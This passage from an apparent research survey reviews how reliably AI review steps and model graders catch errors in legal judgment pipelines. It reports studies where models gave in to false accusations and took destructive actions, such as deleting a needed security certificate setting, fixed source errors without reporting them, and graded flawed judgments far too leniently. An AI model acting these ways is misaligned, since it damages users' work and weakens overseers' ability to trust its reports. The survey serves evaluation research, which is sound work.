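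The figure covers only appealed cases that went to a full decision, so it does not mean that a tenth of all judgments are wrong. Some reversals result from evidence that the first court never saw, and a judgment that no one appealed may still be wrong. In the tyre case, reasonable judges might also disagree about whether the driver should have noticed the dip, but the scoring counts GPT-4o's answer as a mistake either way.

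Reversed judgments can also be useful for testing, because they are real judgments with known problems. *AppellateGen* gave models the first judgment and any new facts from the appeal, and asked them to write the appeal judgment. Half of the 1,000 test cases had ended in reversal. A single call to a large Qwen model got the direction of the appeal decision right in 61.42% of cases, and a four-stage pipeline using the same model did so in 67.24%. The pipeline also beat single-model methods that used the same number of calls for voting among several answers or for self-review.

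The stage that decides the outcome before the writing begins contributed little by itself. A smaller Qwen model scored 57.92% when it wrote the judgment directly and 58.05% when only that stage was added. With all four stages it scored 61.27%, so most of the gain came from identifying the disputed issues and finding the law.

Predicting a reversal resembles the work of a judge step, which also has to decide whether a finished text is wrong. With equal numbers of good and bad judgments, accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the share of good judgments that the reviewer accepts:

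accuracy = (catch rate + 1 − false alarm rate) / 2

An accuracy of 67% would fit, for example, a catch rate of 67% and a false alarm rate of 33%. Of 1,000 ordinary appeals, about 107 end in reversal. A reviewer with those rates would flag about 72 of these, but also about 295 of the 893 judgments that the appeal court upheld, so about four out of five warnings would be false. A human judge who received such warnings might soon start to ignore them.

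These rates may not carry over to a judge step that reviews a model's draft, since models and human judges make different mistakes. The test may also be easier than a live appeal, because the new facts come from the appeal judgment and can contain clues to the result.

Because these tests measure agreement with past courts, a pipeline can also score higher by repeating those courts' biases, and better data would not remove this problem. If courts in some region regularly gave harsher sentences to one group of defendants, a pipeline that learned the pattern would score higher than one that treated the defendants equally, and a judge step that corrected the bias would appear to make the results worse. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that historical judgments may contain such biases.

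## Experiments that plant errors before the judge step

Tests on decided cases don't reveal how many errors reached the judge step. Experiments with planted errors avoid this problem because the researchers know which errors they put in.

Most of these experiments test a single review or decision step, using prepared material in place of the earlier stages' output, and few use legal documents. They are therefore better evidence of how a judge step can fail than of how often it would fail in court.

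### A false fact in counsel's argument

The closest test to a judge step is the Court part of RI-Bench, a benchmark for models that turn material from others into a decision. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the role of presiding judge in 120 US Supreme Court cases. Each model could read the case facts, the legal question and excerpts from both sides' oral arguments, and had to write a ruling. One side's argument contained a false statement about procedure, usually about what the lower court had decided. The correct fact was in the case record, which the model could read.

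Each model ruled on each case four times, covering two versions of the arguments with two prompts each. One version put the false statement in the argument of the side that had won the real case, and the other put it in the losing side's argument. One prompt gave only the role and the task. The other added six duties, such as judging arguments by their legal merit and the evidence in the record.

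Of 3,832 usable rulings, 111 (2.9%) repeated the false statement as fact. With the basic prompt, only 9% of rulings stated that counsel had been wrong, compared with 25% when the prompt stated the duties. Most of the others gave the correct fact without mentioning the error.

| Model | Repeated the error, basic prompt | Repeated the error, duties stated | Openly corrected it, basic prompt | Openly corrected it, duties stated |
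|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2% | 1% | 53% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 1% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2% | 3% | 10% | 47% |
| GLM-5.3 | 5% | 6% | 3% | 24% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 7% | 7% | 0% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

A ruling that uses the right fact without noting the error in a source is still correct on that point, but the human judge who signs it doesn't learn that the source was unreliable and may contain other mistakes. In a pipeline, if the case structurer misread the file and a later step corrected the error without reporting it, nobody would think to check the rest of the structurer's output.

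The 2.9% rate is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the models checked the record. Supreme Court cases are famous, so a model may have avoided the error by remembering from training what the lower court decided. Running the same cases without the correct record would help to separate memory from checking. Memory is unlikely to help in a dispute like the Song case, which a model has probably never read about.

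The models also had help finding the errors, because they were instructed to begin with the procedural history, including the lower court's holding, and about 90% of the planted errors concerned that holding or the procedural posture. A judge step would have no comparable instruction to check the receipts for Song's transport costs. The false statement also came from an advocate, whose claims a judge expects the other side to dispute, while no opponent disputes a fact analyser's output. Finally, Xie and colleagues planted no errors of legal reasoning, such as a real precedent cited for the wrong rule.

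The count is uncertain. A model grader, Gemini 3.8 Flash, labelled the rulings and had to support each label with an exact quotation. Three annotators then labelled a sample of 100 rulings. By majority, they confirmed only 5 of the 15 adoptions the grader found in the sample and added none, which would put the true rate closer to 1%. But the annotators often disagreed, and one annotator's labels would imply a rate of 13% and almost no benefit from stating the duties.

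### Lost limitations and a second tier that agrees

Another part of RI-Bench tested for something closer to an error of omission. Models in the role of a UK parliamentary committee chair wrote reports from the written evidence in 120 real inquiries. In each inquiry, the researchers had added two limitations, such as a small sample or a restriction to one region, to one claim from each of two witnesses. When the models cited these claims, they omitted both limitations 47% of the time with the basic prompt and 33% of the time when the prompt stated the chair's duties.

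With the basic prompt, the rate ranged from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 65% for GLM-5.3-Flash. The absolute rate depends heavily on who reads the reports, since the three human annotators' figures ranged from 14% to 85%. The comparison between prompts is somewhat more reliable. Among claims that a model cited under both prompts, the loss fell from 46% to 33%, so the improvement doesn't come only from citing different claims.

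Courts depend on limitations like these. If a doctor wrote that Song's scar might need treatment, subject to another examination in a year, a summary that left out that condition would make the 40,000 yuan look proved.

The remaining part of the benchmark had two decision-makers in sequence, like a drafting stage followed by a judge step. A model acting as area chair read a scientific paper, four reviews of it and its writers' reply, then recommended whether a conference should accept the paper. A program chair received the recommendation and the same documents and made the final decision. Three of the reviews were vague and argued against the conference's actual decision, while the fourth was detailed and argued for it.

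The final decision matched the recommendation in 933 of 944 cases (99%). Even when the program chair had instructions to override a recommendation based only on a vote count, the two matched in 891 of 939 cases (95%). One model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, produced 28 of the 48 disagreements.

Agreement between the two stages doesn't prove that either is wrong. Models that saw only the paper disagreed with the conference's actual decision 31% of the time, but that decision may itself have been wrong. Still, a last stage that changes about 1% of decisions can correct at most about 1% of them, however many mistakes the earlier stage makes.

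### A gap in the record

A reviewer that checks citations may rely on a list of which documents are still in force, and such lists are often incomplete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested what happens when the list has a gap. The study used internet standards instead of law because their publisher keeps an exact index of which standard replaced which.

The test used 48 cases in which a newer standard had replaced an old one. In each case, a model reviewed an answer that cited the old standard. The reviewer received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no sentence in the abstracts announced the replacement. In some runs it also received a line from an amendment record. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so the line for 24 of the old standards wrongly read "in force". The table shows how many of these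 24 errors each reviewer caught for the right reason.

| Reviewer | Documents only | Record line "in force" | Record line "no replacement recorded" | Line labelled an unverified note | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

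Gemini had enough evidence to catch 23 of the 24 errors but caught only one when the record was silent. The line had this effect even when it was true. "No replacement recorded" accurately described the damaged record, and all four models still caught few errors.

With a complete record, the reviewers caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors. An ordinary program that looked up each document would have caught all 48, so a good result here is weak evidence of a reviewer's ability. Where the record had gaps, the same program would have caught none, and Gemini and Gemma did about the same.

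Nearly all the missed errors passed without comment. When Shah and colleagues added a way to report that the record and the documents conflicted, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 errors, and the other models used it for zero to three. At least for Gemini, the lack of comment was partly because the original reply form had no place to report such a conflict.

Labelling the "in force" line as unverified, or warning that the record was incomplete, led every model except Gemma to catch most of the errors it had stopped catching. The false alarms also returned. The test included 48 older standards that a newer one had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly called 8 of them replaced with only the documents, none with the "in force" line, and 8 again with the warning. The models apparently switched from relying on the record to relying on their own reading, instead of weighing one against the other.

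The numbers are small, but a second random choice of deleted replacements, half of them new, gave the same pattern. It is less clear how far the result applies to law. In 33 of the 48 pairs, the old and new standards had nearly identical titles, which made the replacement easier to spot. In the other 15 pairs, Claude caught 7 errors from the documents alone and Gemma caught 2. Changes in the law also often amend a few articles and leave the rest in force, which the test doesn't cover.

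### What counts as a catch

Some reviewer models object to almost everything. In a pilot by Shah and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 outdated citations, but it also objected to 43 of 48 answers that cited the same documents for an earlier date, when they were still in force. Adding two worked examples to the prompt, one of them a correct answer that passed, cut those false alarms to 5. *trajectory-judge* (2026) planted faults in records of models' step-by-step work and found that one small model was as likely to flag a sound record as a faulty one.

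Models also have difficulty identifying an error's type and location. In the same study, a larger model that read every step detected 257 of 300 planted faults but gave the wrong type for 74 of them. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) asked models to find a planted error in a record of 30 steps. GPT-4.1 named the right step 59% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 57% of the time, although both knew from the prompt that the record contained an error. A judge step that sends work back to an earlier stage would need to identify where the error occurred.

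The legal evidence from planted errors concerns citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. The best reported result came from GPT-5 working as an agent, which caught 84.4% of the errors but had an F1 of only 55.0%. If both figures describe the same set of flags, only about 41% of the flags marked actual errors. All five models tested had trouble with the subtler kinds of error, and restricted access to legal sources limited even the best agents.

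The scoring can also go wrong. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a model grader that counted mistakes against the models that had reported them in one another's work. The Court test nearly had the same problem. Simple text-matching rules would have counted 396 adoptions instead of 111, mostly because rulings quoted the false statement to reject it. An experiment on a judge step that rewrites its draft would need to guard against this, since an openly corrected error still appears in the text.

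### Reviewers that spoil correct work

In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) gave reviewers both correct and flawed proposals. The task was to choose, from seven policies, the one with the lowest total loss for everyone among those that kept one protected person's loss below a limit. The reviewer received a proposal and recommended a policy, which became the final choice.

When the proposal was already the best policy, two small models acting as reviewers, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, each replaced it with a worse one in 85 of 96 cases. The rate depends strongly on task difficulty. In an easier version with only one acceptable policy, the same models replaced 8 and 5 of 96 correct proposals with wrong ones.

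Ali then applied a rule called an evidence gate to the same recommendations. A change took effect only if the reviewer gave figures showing that the proposal broke the limit and that the replacement respected it, and a program checked those figures. By design, the gate left every correct proposal unchanged. It also didn't reduce exact repairs when the proposal broke the limit. But it couldn't improve a proposal that was acceptable but second-best. In another task, choosing public projects, the gate lowered accuracy on such proposals by 51 percentage points with Qwen and 88 with Mistral.

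Letting the reviewer keep, replace or escalate a proposal worked for only one of the two models. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals, but it also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the limit. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals. Neither model escalated a case.

These small models worked on artificial tasks, so their results are not a reason to expect a current model to spoil 85 of 96 judgments. The design is still relevant because the first version of the review always required a recommendation, much as the last call in the six-stage program always has to write a new judgment. A pipeline could use a gate for part of that work. For example, the judge step might change the award for Song's medical costs only if it cited a bill that supported the new figure, and ordinary code could confirm that the bill was in the file. No such check can determine a fair sum for distress, so a gate would have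 to leave that figure unchanged or refer it to the human judge.

The model that did the work can also damage it after the review, when responding to criticism. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested this with 365 tasks, mostly the kind of computer work that companies give to agents. Each task reached a correct state, and then a message or file falsely blamed the work for a later problem. The model had access to evidence that supported the work but not to the facts that would have settled the matter. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more information.

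Across 14 models, the share of runs in which the false accusation led to damage ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. GPT-5.6 Sol damaged the work in 48.2% of runs. In one, it deleted a website's security certificate setting after acknowledging that the site needed it and had no replacement. Even when Claude Sonnet 5 had cited the supporting evidence in full before acting, it damaged the work in 8% of runs. Accusations from someone in authority did more harm than other kinds of pressure.

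The same problem could arise in pipelines where a reviewer rejects drafts and returns them with comments, such as the one by Liao and colleagues. With each false alarm, a stage labelled "supervisor" tells the drafting model that a correct draft is wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, a reviewer with a 5% false alarm rate rejected 39 correct ones. If drafting models gave in at the rates that Mao and colleagues found, they would introduce errors into between 5 and 23 of those 39. The rates for legal drafts may be very different, but a pipeline's operator could measure them by deliberately rejecting some correct drafts.

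Simple protections reduced the share of damaged runs. When Mao and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 not to undo verified work without new evidence they could check, the share fell from 42% to 13%. It fell to 12% when destructive actions were blocked until the model cited such evidence or a user confirmed, and to 11% when the block switched on only if the model seemed to be giving in. However, every accusation in the test was false, so these results don't show whether the protections would also stop a model from fixing a real mistake.

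### Inputs, independence and stated duties

These experiments suggest that a reviewer's inputs matter a great deal. In the Court test, models saw a correct record alongside the false statement and rarely repeated the false statement. In the test by Molfetta and colleagues, models had only an altered legal text, and most of them scored below chance. The tasks and models differ, so the gap between the results doesn't measure the value of a correct source, but it supports giving the judge step the original documents.

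The test with internet standards shows that the documents alone may not be enough, because a short official-looking line can outweigh them. The six-stage program passes facts to its judge step under a similar label, "verified facts". Researchers could easily relabel them "unverified notes from an earlier stage" and test both labels on cases with planted errors to see whether the change helps. They would also need to count false alarms, which rose when Shah and colleagues made their reviewers less trusting.

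A reviewer can detect some errors only by seeing the intermediate work. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes a medical agent that skips a required laboratory check but reaches the same final answer as it would have with the check. The legal equivalent is a draft that cites the right article although the search never confirmed that it was in force. But in *trajectory-judge*, reading the steps didn't lead the reviewer to check the final reply against the evidence, so a pipeline may need separate checks for the process and the text.

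Independence is harder to judge from these designs. The program chair almost always agreed with the area chair, as one would expect when two stages read the same documents and one also sees the other's conclusion. Using a stronger model doesn't remove the problem of shared input. The largest model that Yu and colleagues tested was the most accurate in every arrangement before they planted errors, but its accuracy fell by 21 to 33 percentage points when all its calls received the same false information.

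Planted errors may also be easier to catch than a pipeline's own. Researchers write the planted errors or have a model write them, whereas a judge step usually reviews text from the same model it runs on or a similar one. Jin and colleagues found that models were much more likely to accept an error they had made themselves. If a pipeline uses one model throughout, its catch rate for planted errors is therefore probably higher than for its own. Researchers could test this by collecting real mistakes from the drafting model and giving them to judge steps built on the same model and on different ones.

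Stating the reviewer's duties helped in all three parts of RI-Bench, but unevenly and with some drawbacks. In the Court test, it led to more open corrections but did not reduce the number of adopted errors, and it did not help GPT-5.6 Luna or Qwen. In the peer-review test, it reduced the share of decisions that followed three vague reviews from 48% to 28%. It also reduced agreement with the majority from 99% to 91% when the majority's reviews were the detailed ones and supported the conference's real decision. The duties seem to have made the models both more careful about weak arguments and more willing to disagree in general.

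### The missing test of a full legal pipeline

No published experiment appears to have planted errors in the early stages of a complete judgment-writing pipeline and measured how many its judge step removed. The closest legal work is *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for hallucinations in legal agents. Its model grader reads the whole run, including intermediate reasoning and search results, because some errors don't show in the final answer. The benchmark measures whether errors occur in a run, not whether a final stage removes a known error.

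Researchers could run this experiment on the six-stage program without much difficulty. They could start with cases the pipeline judged correctly and change one intermediate result at a time. In the Song case, they could delete the doctor's opinion from the structurer's output, replace an article in the search results with a repealed version, or add the 40,000 yuan for future treatment to the damages table. They would then run the remaining stages and compare the draft with the final text. Runs with no planted error would show how often the judge step makes a correct draft wrong.

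The hard part is producing a reliable answer key. Shah and colleagues first built their test on Indian rules for rooftop solar power and had a model draft the key. Human checkers reached a different outcome from the key in 18 of 60 cases and accepted only 57% of the key's answers that they examined. The researchers therefore treated that study as descriptive and moved the test to internet standards. A legal version could begin with errors involving dates, sums and repealed articles, which can be checked against a court file or an official register, and then move on to errors of reasoning, on which lawyers may disagree.

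## Comparisons of model reviewers with legal experts

Researchers have also asked models to review finished legal texts and compared the results with known errors or legal experts' opinions. The models do nearly as well as people when the errors are of a few known kinds, but they can be badly wrong when they judge the quality of legal reasoning.

### Errors edited into real judgments

*AR-BENCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can review criminal judgments that Chinese courts have already issued. China's public prosecution service does this kind of review and can ask for a retrial. The benchmark has 8,700 single-defendant judgments, mostly built from the JuDGE collection.

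A prosecutor explained the common types of error to three graduate students, who then created the flawed judgments. They changed the reasons and the order but not the facts. In one case, the court had convicted a man of contract fraud for deceiving people into giving him deposits and loans. The students replaced the court's reasons and order with text from a similar case of ordinary fraud, which raised the fine from 5,000 yuan to 80,000. In another case, a drunk taxi driver caused a crash and then became violent while officials were having his blood taken. The edited judgment convicted him of dangerous driving but left out the charge of obstructing officials. Other edits put a fine or prison term outside the legal range, or moved a sentence close to the maximum and deleted the mitigating circumstances from the reasons.

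Each model had to say whether a judgment contained an error, name the type of error (charge, prison term or fine), and supply the correct charge, term or fine once it knew the type. The table shows seven of the 14 models.

| Model | Detection accuracy | Estimated catch rate | Estimated false alarm rate | Classification, macro-F1 | Correction, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 92% | 94% | 14% | 94.5 | 64.4 |
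| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 92% | 98% | 29% | 93.2 | 63.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 88% | 87% | 9% | 90.6 | 66.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 86% | 87% | 16% | 89.1 | 44.7 |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 78% | 6% | 89.6 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66% | 58% | 5% | 63.9 | 44.5 |
| LawLLM-7B | 26% | 8% | 1% | 34.2 | 31.2 |

Li and colleagues do not report catch rates or false alarm rates. The estimates here come from their accuracy, precision and recall figures, which are consistent with a test set where about 80% of the judgments are in one class. The estimates are based on the assumption that this larger class is the flawed judgments, because that agrees better with the other results. If the larger class were the sound judgments, Qwen3-Max would have a catch rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 6%.

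Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2-Thinking had almost the same accuracy, but Kimi apparently rejected twice as many sound judgments as Qwen. GPT-4o's accuracy of 81% was only one percentage point higher than a program would score by always choosing the larger class, which contained 80% of the cases. LawLLM-7B, a small model trained on legal texts, approved nearly every judgment.

In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, 226 of them wrong, a reviewer with Qwen3-Max's estimated rates would let only about 15 wrong drafts through. It would also reject about 108 correct drafts, a third of all its rejections. At least for errors like these, it would be a much better reviewer than the one in that example, which caught 60% of wrong drafts.

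Correcting errors was much harder than detecting them. GPT-5.1 found most errors but had a macro-F1 of only 44.7 for correcting them, even though the error type was known. Li and colleagues found that correcting a wrong charge was fairly easy, while restoring a missing charge was hard. Correction scores matter as much as the detection rate for a judge step that rewrites its draft.

The classification scores are probably too high because the calculation left out answers that the scoring program could not read. Li and colleagues say these included cases in which models failed to report an error.

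They also varied the input for Qwen3-Max. Given only the facts and the flawed order, the model detected errors with 91.8% accuracy. Adding the flawed reasons raised this to 94.6%, but adding the text of the statutes that the flawed judgment cited lowered it to 92.8%. Giving a judge step more legal text may therefore not help if an earlier stage chose the wrong statutes, because a wrong article can make a wrong order look well supported.

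### People on the same judgments

Li and colleagues gave 150 of the cases to human annotators, with the same inputs as the models. The scores are macro-F1.

| | Detection | Classification | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 49.5 | 100.0 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 48.5 | 92.0 | 53.8 |

The detection scores are probably low because the sample contained only flawed judgments. With no sound judgments to identify, the F1 for that class would be zero, and the average of the two classes could not exceed 50. The scores would then mean that the annotators caught about 98% of the errors and Qwen3-Max about 94%. They do not measure how often either would reject a sound judgment.

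The gap is larger in correction. This may not be a comparison with legal experts, because Li and colleagues do not say whether the annotators were lawyers. They also use the word "annotators" for the students who made the edits. If those students also took the test, they knew which kinds of error to look for.

### High marks for wrong law

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and candidates for membership must write a judgment in a two-hour exam. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) ran a pipeline on three different models and entered its output in this exam. The pipeline extracted dates and fees, assessed each allegation, searched earlier rulings and commentary, and wrote the judgment. The official examining committee then marked the three texts.

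GPT-4o also graded them. Its prompt contained eight criteria taken from the committee's documents and the correct legal analysis of the case.

| Model that wrote the judgment | Total out of 100: committee | Total: GPT-4o | Use of legal provisions, out of 30: committee | Legal provisions: GPT-4o | Analysis of facts, out of 30: committee | Facts: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 | 5 | 27 |
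| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 | 8 | 27 |
| Bielik, a Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 | 4 | 25 |

The committee marked every text below the pass mark of 50, while GPT-4o marked them all well above it. The two sets of marks were close only for language and style. The committee found citations of nonexistent articles, real provisions applied to the wrong point, and earlier rulings that had little to do with the case. GPT-4.1 had also misidentified the legal issue and addressed a problem the facts did not raise.

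GPT-4o also failed to separate the texts clearly. The committee separated the best and the worst by 29 points, and GPT-4o by 5. It gave Bielik's text 85 points, although the committee considered it little more than an outline.

A grader with the correct analysis in its prompt should have noticed citations to irrelevant or nonexistent articles. It may have missed them because it had to award points for broad qualities, such as the use of applicable law, instead of checking each citation against that analysis. Good writing may also have hidden the faults. Karp and colleagues report that the judgments at first seemed legally valid even to the committee, which saw the problems only on closer reading.

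This test used only three texts and one grader, a model that is now old. The committee probably knew that models had written the texts, which may have made it stricter, but strictness alone can't explain a difference of 28 points out of 30 on the legal provisions.

### Reviewers that agree with one another

Most other comparisons report agreement as a single number. Cohen's kappa measures how often two reviewers give the same answer beyond chance, so 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two reviewers order a set of texts, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Because it compares only the order, a grader that gave every judgment 50 points too many could still have a rank correlation of 1.

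*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) used newer models. GPT-5.4 received the facts of European Court of Human Rights cases about freedom of expression and had to reason to a decision. The Court decides such cases in four steps, considering whether the state interfered with the right, whether the law allowed the interference, whether its aim was legitimate, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students rated GPT-5.4's reasoning in 22 cases on a scale of 1 to 5, with the Court's own reasoning for comparison. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro rated the same reasoning under the same instructions.

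The graders matched the students 96% to 98% of the time on whether a step was present. They also rated how thoroughly the reasoning dealt with each step, and the rank correlation between those ratings and the students' average rating was 0.33 for GPT-5.5, 0.24 for DeepSeek and 0.16 for Claude. The graders agreed with one another much more than the students did, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another measure that corrects for chance) of 0.41, compared with 0.09 for the students. Raina and colleagues conclude that the graders are consistent but are not a valid substitute for people.

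The students' ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time, so their low alpha does not indicate wide disagreement. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, and the students would often have matched by chance because almost all ratings were 4 or 5.

But the low alpha also makes the graders look worse than they may be. If 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one student's rating, a standard formula puts the reliability of the average of three at

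3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23

The highest correlation one would expect between that average and any other rating is about 0.48, the square root of 0.23. Even a perfect grader would therefore have looked mediocre in this test, and GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is not far below that limit. The result is good evidence against trusting a grader's exact score for one text, but weaker evidence that the graders judge legal reasoning badly. They did rank the three ways of prompting GPT-5.4 in the same order as the students did.

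The study also tested whether reasoning was rated as more thorough when the prediction was correct. GPT-5.4 predicted the Court's decision correctly in 77% to 82% of cases, depending on the prompt, while always predicting a violation would have scored 77%. The students' thoroughness ratings averaged 4.27 for correct predictions and 4.20 for wrong ones, and the correlation was only 0.08. The test could have missed a modest link because there were so few wrong predictions and the ratings were so similar. Still, checking whether a draft's reasoning looks thorough would do little to help a judge step spot a wrong result.

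One of the cases, *Tergek v. Türkiye*, which concerned printed material sent to a prisoner, shows how thorough reasoning can go wrong. GPT-5.4 wrote that the facts strongly supported a finding that the interference was unlawful, but went on to the next step without reaching a firm conclusion. It had relied on a Turkish court's ruling that the Constitutional Court later overturned. It also missed that prison staff could not reasonably check large numbers of photocopies for hidden messages, a practical point that decided the case. Part of the error came from missing information, because the Court also relied on the parties' submissions, which GPT-5.4 did not have.

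### Stronger agreement on appeals

The 50-case check in *AppellateGen* found much better agreement between its grader, DeepSeek-V3.2, and legal experts, with rank correlations of 0.77 for the verdict, 0.71 for the logic, 0.63 for the use of law and 0.45 for the facts.

The verdict score was the easiest to get right. DeepSeek had the real outcome and instructions to give zero whenever a draft affirmed a judgment that the real court had reversed, or reversed one that it had affirmed. Experts who also marked those drafts down heavily would agree with DeepSeek, even if neither they nor the model had examined the reasoning closely. The drafts also varied much more in quality than those in the human rights study, which makes it easier for two reviewers to rank them in the same order.

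The kappa for predicting reversals was 0.452, which the paper calls substantial but which would be moderate on most scales. If affirmances and reversals were about equally common, this kappa means agreement in roughly 73% of cases. That is low for a simple question with two answers, though the paper does not explain exactly which answers it compared.

At the other extreme, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, found almost no dependable agreement between models and a legal expert. Three older open-weight models and the expert judged whether short extracts from human rights cases supported a finding of a violation and were sufficient to reach one. Another legal expert had chosen some of the extracts, and two computer methods had chosen the others, which were often broken phrases. Across 30 sets of extracts, the models' kappa with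 the expert who judged them ranged from −0.23 to 0.40, and the highest value had a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71. Adding examples of that expert's assessments to the prompt did not reliably improve agreement.

### Why the results differ

The studies measured different things, and some of their numbers cannot be compared directly.

| Study | What the model had to judge | Answer key in the prompt | Standard | Result |
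|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Whether a criminal judgment contains an error | No | Errors the researchers made | Up to 92% accuracy |
| Karp and colleagues | Quality of 3 exam judgments | Yes | Examining committee | Marks 51 to 77 points too high |
| Raina and colleagues | Thoroughness of reasoning in 22 cases | Yes | 3 law students | Rank correlation 0.16 to 0.33 |
| *AppellateGen* | Quality of 50 appeal judgments | Yes | 4 legal experts | Rank correlation 0.45 to 0.77 |
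| Namazov and colleagues | Whether 30 sets of extracts support a violation | No | 1 legal expert | Kappa −0.23 to 0.40 |

The type of question seems to matter more than whether the model reviewer has an answer key. A prison term outside the legal range is wrong regardless of the reviewer's preferences, but the thoroughness of an argument is a matter of degree. An answer key does not explain the pattern, since the model with the worst results had one and the models with the best results did not.

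Research outside law has found similar results. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a long text met a specific requirement. The score was the average of two shares, the share of met requirements identified correctly and the share of unmet requirements identified correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7% on research reports, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% on records of programming work. Humans scored about the same, at 94.5% and 90.5% respectively. On the research reports, GPT-5.4 scored 95.1% when checking format but 86.4% when checking logic.

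People also agree more on narrow questions. Two groups of annotators working for Peng and colleagues agreed with a kappa of 0.81, after the researchers removed requirements that were ambiguous or a matter of preference. The same criteria would exclude much of a legal judgment, such as the sum for distress in the Song case.

The age of the models probably explains some of the poor results, particularly those of GPT-4o and the open-weight models, but not all of them, because the weak correlations in the human rights study came from much newer models. The small samples add uncertainty to all the results. Experts are also an imperfect standard. On the Polish exam, the committee reportedly criticised Claude for naming one adjudicator instead of three and GPT-4.1 for naming several instead of one, although both were writing about the same case. One of these criticisms must be wrong, though the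 mistake may be in the paper rather than in the marking.

### How a weak grader distorts a benchmark

Many scores for judgment-writing systems come from model graders, so a grader's errors affect the apparent quality of the systems. Suppose a grader simply marks each judgment right or wrong. If p is the share that is really right, c the grader's catch rate and f its false alarm rate, then

share marked right = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − c)

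If a grader catches 60% of errors (c = 60%) and wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs (f = 5%), a system that is right 50% of the time scores 67.5%, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 73%. Both scores are too high, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5.5. The ranking is still correct, but only because the grader has the same error rates for both systems. If it caught only 40% of the weaker system's errors, perhaps because that system writes more fluently or uses a model related to the grader, the weaker system would score 77.5% and rank first.

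*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* gives a real example of uneven treatment, in which a grader penalised models for reporting one another's mistakes. In an experiment with teams of models, letting every model read the others' output appeared to raise the error score from 0.289 to 0.554. Three other model graders then rescored the same texts, counting only false statements that a model made as its own. The increase of 0.265 became a decrease of 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. Models that could read more of their teammates' work had mostly just reported more of its mistakes. No human has yet checked the new labels.

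Using several graders can help. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, does this and cites an earlier study in which pooling three models raised agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best single model. That study measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. Pooling evens out differences in strictness but cannot remove a bias that all the graders share. The three graders in the human rights study agreed with one another far more than with the students, so a panel of them might look more trustworthy than it is.

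If the answer key is wrong, a careful grader will mark correct answers as wrong. Namazov and colleagues checked a widely used 2019 collection of human rights cases and found that only 1,143 of its 5,263 "no violation" labels were right. For most of the others, the Court had declared the case inadmissible and so never decided whether there was a violation.

These problems also make small differences in the whole-pipeline tests harder to trust. GPT-4o graded the J1Bench comparison, in which some systems were less than half a mark apart per case. Most scores there were below 50 out of 100, so GPT-4o was not lenient. Its strictness evidently depends on the instructions and the task, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct for it.

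### From grading to a judge step

A model's failures as a grader are better evidence of how it would perform as a judge step than its successes, which may depend on the answer key. A model that overlooks an invented article when given the correct analysis will probably also overlook it without that analysis, unless it gets a more specific instruction. The ability to rank systems correctly is also not enough to show that a model would work as a judge step, because a benchmark can average over many texts, while a judge step has to decide about one draft.

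The success with narrow questions carries over better to the judge step, as long as that step has the material to answer them. But a model that answers them well may still be unable to apply the law. In the Polish pipeline, GPT-4.1 extracted items such as filing dates and fees with about 98% accuracy in a test on 101 cases, but the judgment it wrote in a separate exam got no points for its use of legal provisions.

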